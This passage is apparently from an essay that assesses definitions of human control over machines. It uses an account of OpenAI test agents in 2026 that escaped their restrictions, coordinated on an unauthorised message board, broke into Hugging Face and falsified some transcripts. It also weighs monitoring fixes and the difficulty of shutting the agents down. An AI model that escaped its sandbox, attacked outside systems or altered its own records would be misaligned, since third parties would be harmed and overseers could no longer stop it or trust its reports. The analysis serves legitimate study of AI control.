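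A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 50 machines, the true kappa could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8.

The raw count of agreements can be misleading. If each assessor had found 45 of the 50 machines to be under control, they would be expected to agree on 41 by chance alone, and the same 40 agreements would give a kappa of about −0.1. A good trial therefore includes many machines that are plausibly not under control.

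Calvert reports a consensus that autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that their users need accurate information, although interpretations of meaningful human control differ. People can agree on words such as "reliable" and still disagree about a particular weapon, so the assessors need real cases.

Assessors must agree on how to apply a definition of control for it to be workable, but agreement alone is little evidence that the definition captures control. For example, assessors who classed a car as controlled whenever it was red would agree almost perfectly, with a kappa close to 1, even though a car's color has no bearing on whether anyone controls it.

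### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or, in most tests, to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around these restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had directed them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

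OpenAI's longer technical report gives the dates that matter for judging who was in control.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and switch it off |
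| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' part in the attack about a week after it ended. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

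OpenAI could have stopped its tests much earlier. Its staff considered ending one test on 27 June, but that would not have been enough to prevent the attack, which METR traces to tests launched from 7 July onwards. The decision to resume testing mattered more. OpenAI had blocked the route its responders knew about, but agents had found another by 8 July.

Stopping everything was harder than stopping one test, because a company can't reliably switch off its models unless it knows where they are all running. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models that drove most of the attack. But on 29 July, OpenAI identified and shut down another version.

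Many of the attacking agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. If a routine time limit ended them, the attack was weakened without anyone controlling it.

These findings need some caution because the account of what OpenAI knew is OpenAI's own. METR investigated how the agents behaved, not how OpenAI detected and handled the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs, but it draws on the same technical report. METR also found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Anyone who uses an AI system's records to assign blame has to check whether the system could have altered them.

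### Who controlled the agents?

Under the operating definition, no human had control, since the agents were doing the work. Under the ability definition, OpenAI was in control throughout, even while its agents were inside another company's servers and nobody at OpenAI knew. That makes it a poor definition for anyone who wants control to lower risk. The ability definition improves if it specifies a result and a deadline. OpenAI was able to prevent the break-in until 11 July, but no longer could by the time it learned what had happened.

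Under the causal definition, OpenAI had control, and so did Hugging Face, which could have had stronger defences. The developers of the test also had control, because they had accidentally included tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

The agents failed the tracking condition. OpenAI wanted them to stay inside the test, and some of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway. One agent paused over this until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Hundreds of agents acted against OpenAI's reasons, which is much better evidence of a disposition than a single car crash. But they influenced one another, so one agent's failure made others more likely. Tests that plant failures for one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate the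 danger of running many together.

The tracing condition is harder to apply. A team had noticed the message board in late May, but OpenAI says the board's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders of the response on 5 July. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether OpenAI met the condition, depending on whether they require someone to have understood what the agents could do or only to have been in a position to understand it. OpenAI may have met the weaker requirement, but nothing in its account shows that anyone actually understood.

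OpenAI had also set limits in advance, as Wood recommends for weapons, but such limits give people control only to the extent that the machine can't get around them. The restricted area in the invented trial worked because the robots couldn't leave it. OpenAI's agents could get around their limits, and the company had evidence of this weeks before the attack.

The fair-blame test doesn't identify a single culprit. The team in May had some of the knowledge, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they had the authority to stop the tests. The on-call staff in June had time, and apparently the means, but it isn't clear how much they knew about what happened in May. The leaders in July had the authority to keep the tests switched off, but on OpenAI's account they lacked a crucial piece of knowledge, though they may have been at fault for not finding it out. The company as a whole had the knowledge, the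 time and the means, so it is easier to justify holding the company responsible than any person in its account.

### What OpenAI tested afterwards

After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task under different arrangements, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This resembles a test with planted failures, although OpenAI ran it on its own models. If people were equally able to step in under both arrangements, the model would count as equally controlled in both under the ability definition, despite the difference in how often it attacks.

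OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If the system worked as planned, the pause would have come almost a day before the break-in.

That would be a great improvement, but an alert wasn't enough on 27 June, when staff investigated a real problem and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would apparently have had to pause it. A known failure is also easier to detect than a new one. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. These would be more convincing if the people who designed the monitoring didn't know what the probes would do.

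### Scoring the definitions

The table scores each definition as good, mixed or poor on each test. "E" marks a score that rests at least partly on experiments or real incidents, and "A" marks one that rests on argument, including invented examples. "Unknown" means neither the evidence nor the arguments give a clear answer.

| Definition | Paired cases | Planted failures | Fair blame | Cheapest compliance | Agreement |
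|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating definition | Poor (A) | Unknown | Poor (E) | Mixed (A) | Good (A) |
| Ability definition, and Dennett's choice among normal states | Poor (A) | Poor (E) | Poor (E) | Poor (A) | Mixed (A) |
| Ability to achieve a named result by a deadline | Mixed (A) | Mixed (E) | Mixed (A) | Mixed (A) | Good (A) |
| Causal definition | Poor (A) | Poor (A) | Poor (E) | Poor (A) | Poor (A) |
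| Frankfurt's readiness to correct | Good (A) | Mixed (A) | Mixed (A) | Mixed (A) | Poor (A) |
| Kalman's complete controllability | Poor (A) | Poor (A) | Poor (A) | Poor (A) | Good (A) |
| Reliable success, as in Shepherd or Chin and colleagues | Good (A) | Good (A) | Poor (A) | Mixed (A) | Poor (A) |
| Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability | Good (A) | Good (A) | Mixed (A) | Mixed (A) | Poor (A) |
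| Meaningful human control, if the person must be able to act | Good (A) | Unknown | Good (A) | Mixed (A) | Poor (E) |
| Advance limits and directives | Good (A) | Mixed (E) | Mixed (A) | Mixed (A) | Good (A) |
| Legal authority, as in aviation | Poor (E) | Poor (E) | Mixed (A) | Poor (A) | Good (A) |

Only nine of the 55 entries rest on evidence, and most of those come from one or two incidents. The ability definition's poor score on planted failures has the best support, because many experiments show drivers and radiologists missing problems they were free to correct. The evidence that meaningful human control does badly on agreement is weaker. It consists of Calvert's survey and conflicting readings of the tracing condition, and a trial with independent assessors might give a better result.

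Several good scores depend on conditions. Reliable success scores well on planted failures almost by definition, if the goal is to avoid harm. Shutdown instructability scores well there because of a mathematical proof, which assumes the human is certain to be vigilant. Meaningful human control would drop to mixed on paired cases and fair blame if it didn't require the person to be able to act on the machine.

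The most useful next experiment would test whether meeting the tracking and tracing conditions averts more harm than only giving a well-rested supervisor enough time to brake. Researchers could build one arrangement of each kind and plant the same failures in both. If the first averted no more harm than the second, its supporters would have to defend it on grounds of fairness alone.

### Safety against fair blame

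Even with perfect test results, a regulator might have to choose between preventing more harm and preventing unfair blame. Suppose it tests two rules about control, and a machine under either rule faces 100 failures. Under the rule that is stricter for machines, the machine causes 20 harms, and the law blames two people who had no fair chance to prevent them. Under the rule that protects supervisors better, the machine causes 30 harms, but nobody is blamed unfairly.

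The first rule prevents ten more harms but causes two injustices, so it is the better rule only if one injustice is less bad than five harms. The planted failures can provide the number of harms and the fair-blame panel can provide the number of injustices, but neither can establish how bad an injustice is compared with a harm. Which rule is better also depends on whether the harms are deaths or dented bumpers, and on whether the people blamed lose their jobs or go to prison.

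A regulator might try to avoid the comparison by setting a minimum standard for each purpose, for example that a rule must avert at least 75 of the 100 failures and lead to no more than one unfair verdict. Neither rule would then pass, and the regulator would have to decide which standard to relax. A pedestrian and a safety driver could accept the same test results and still reasonably disagree about that decision.
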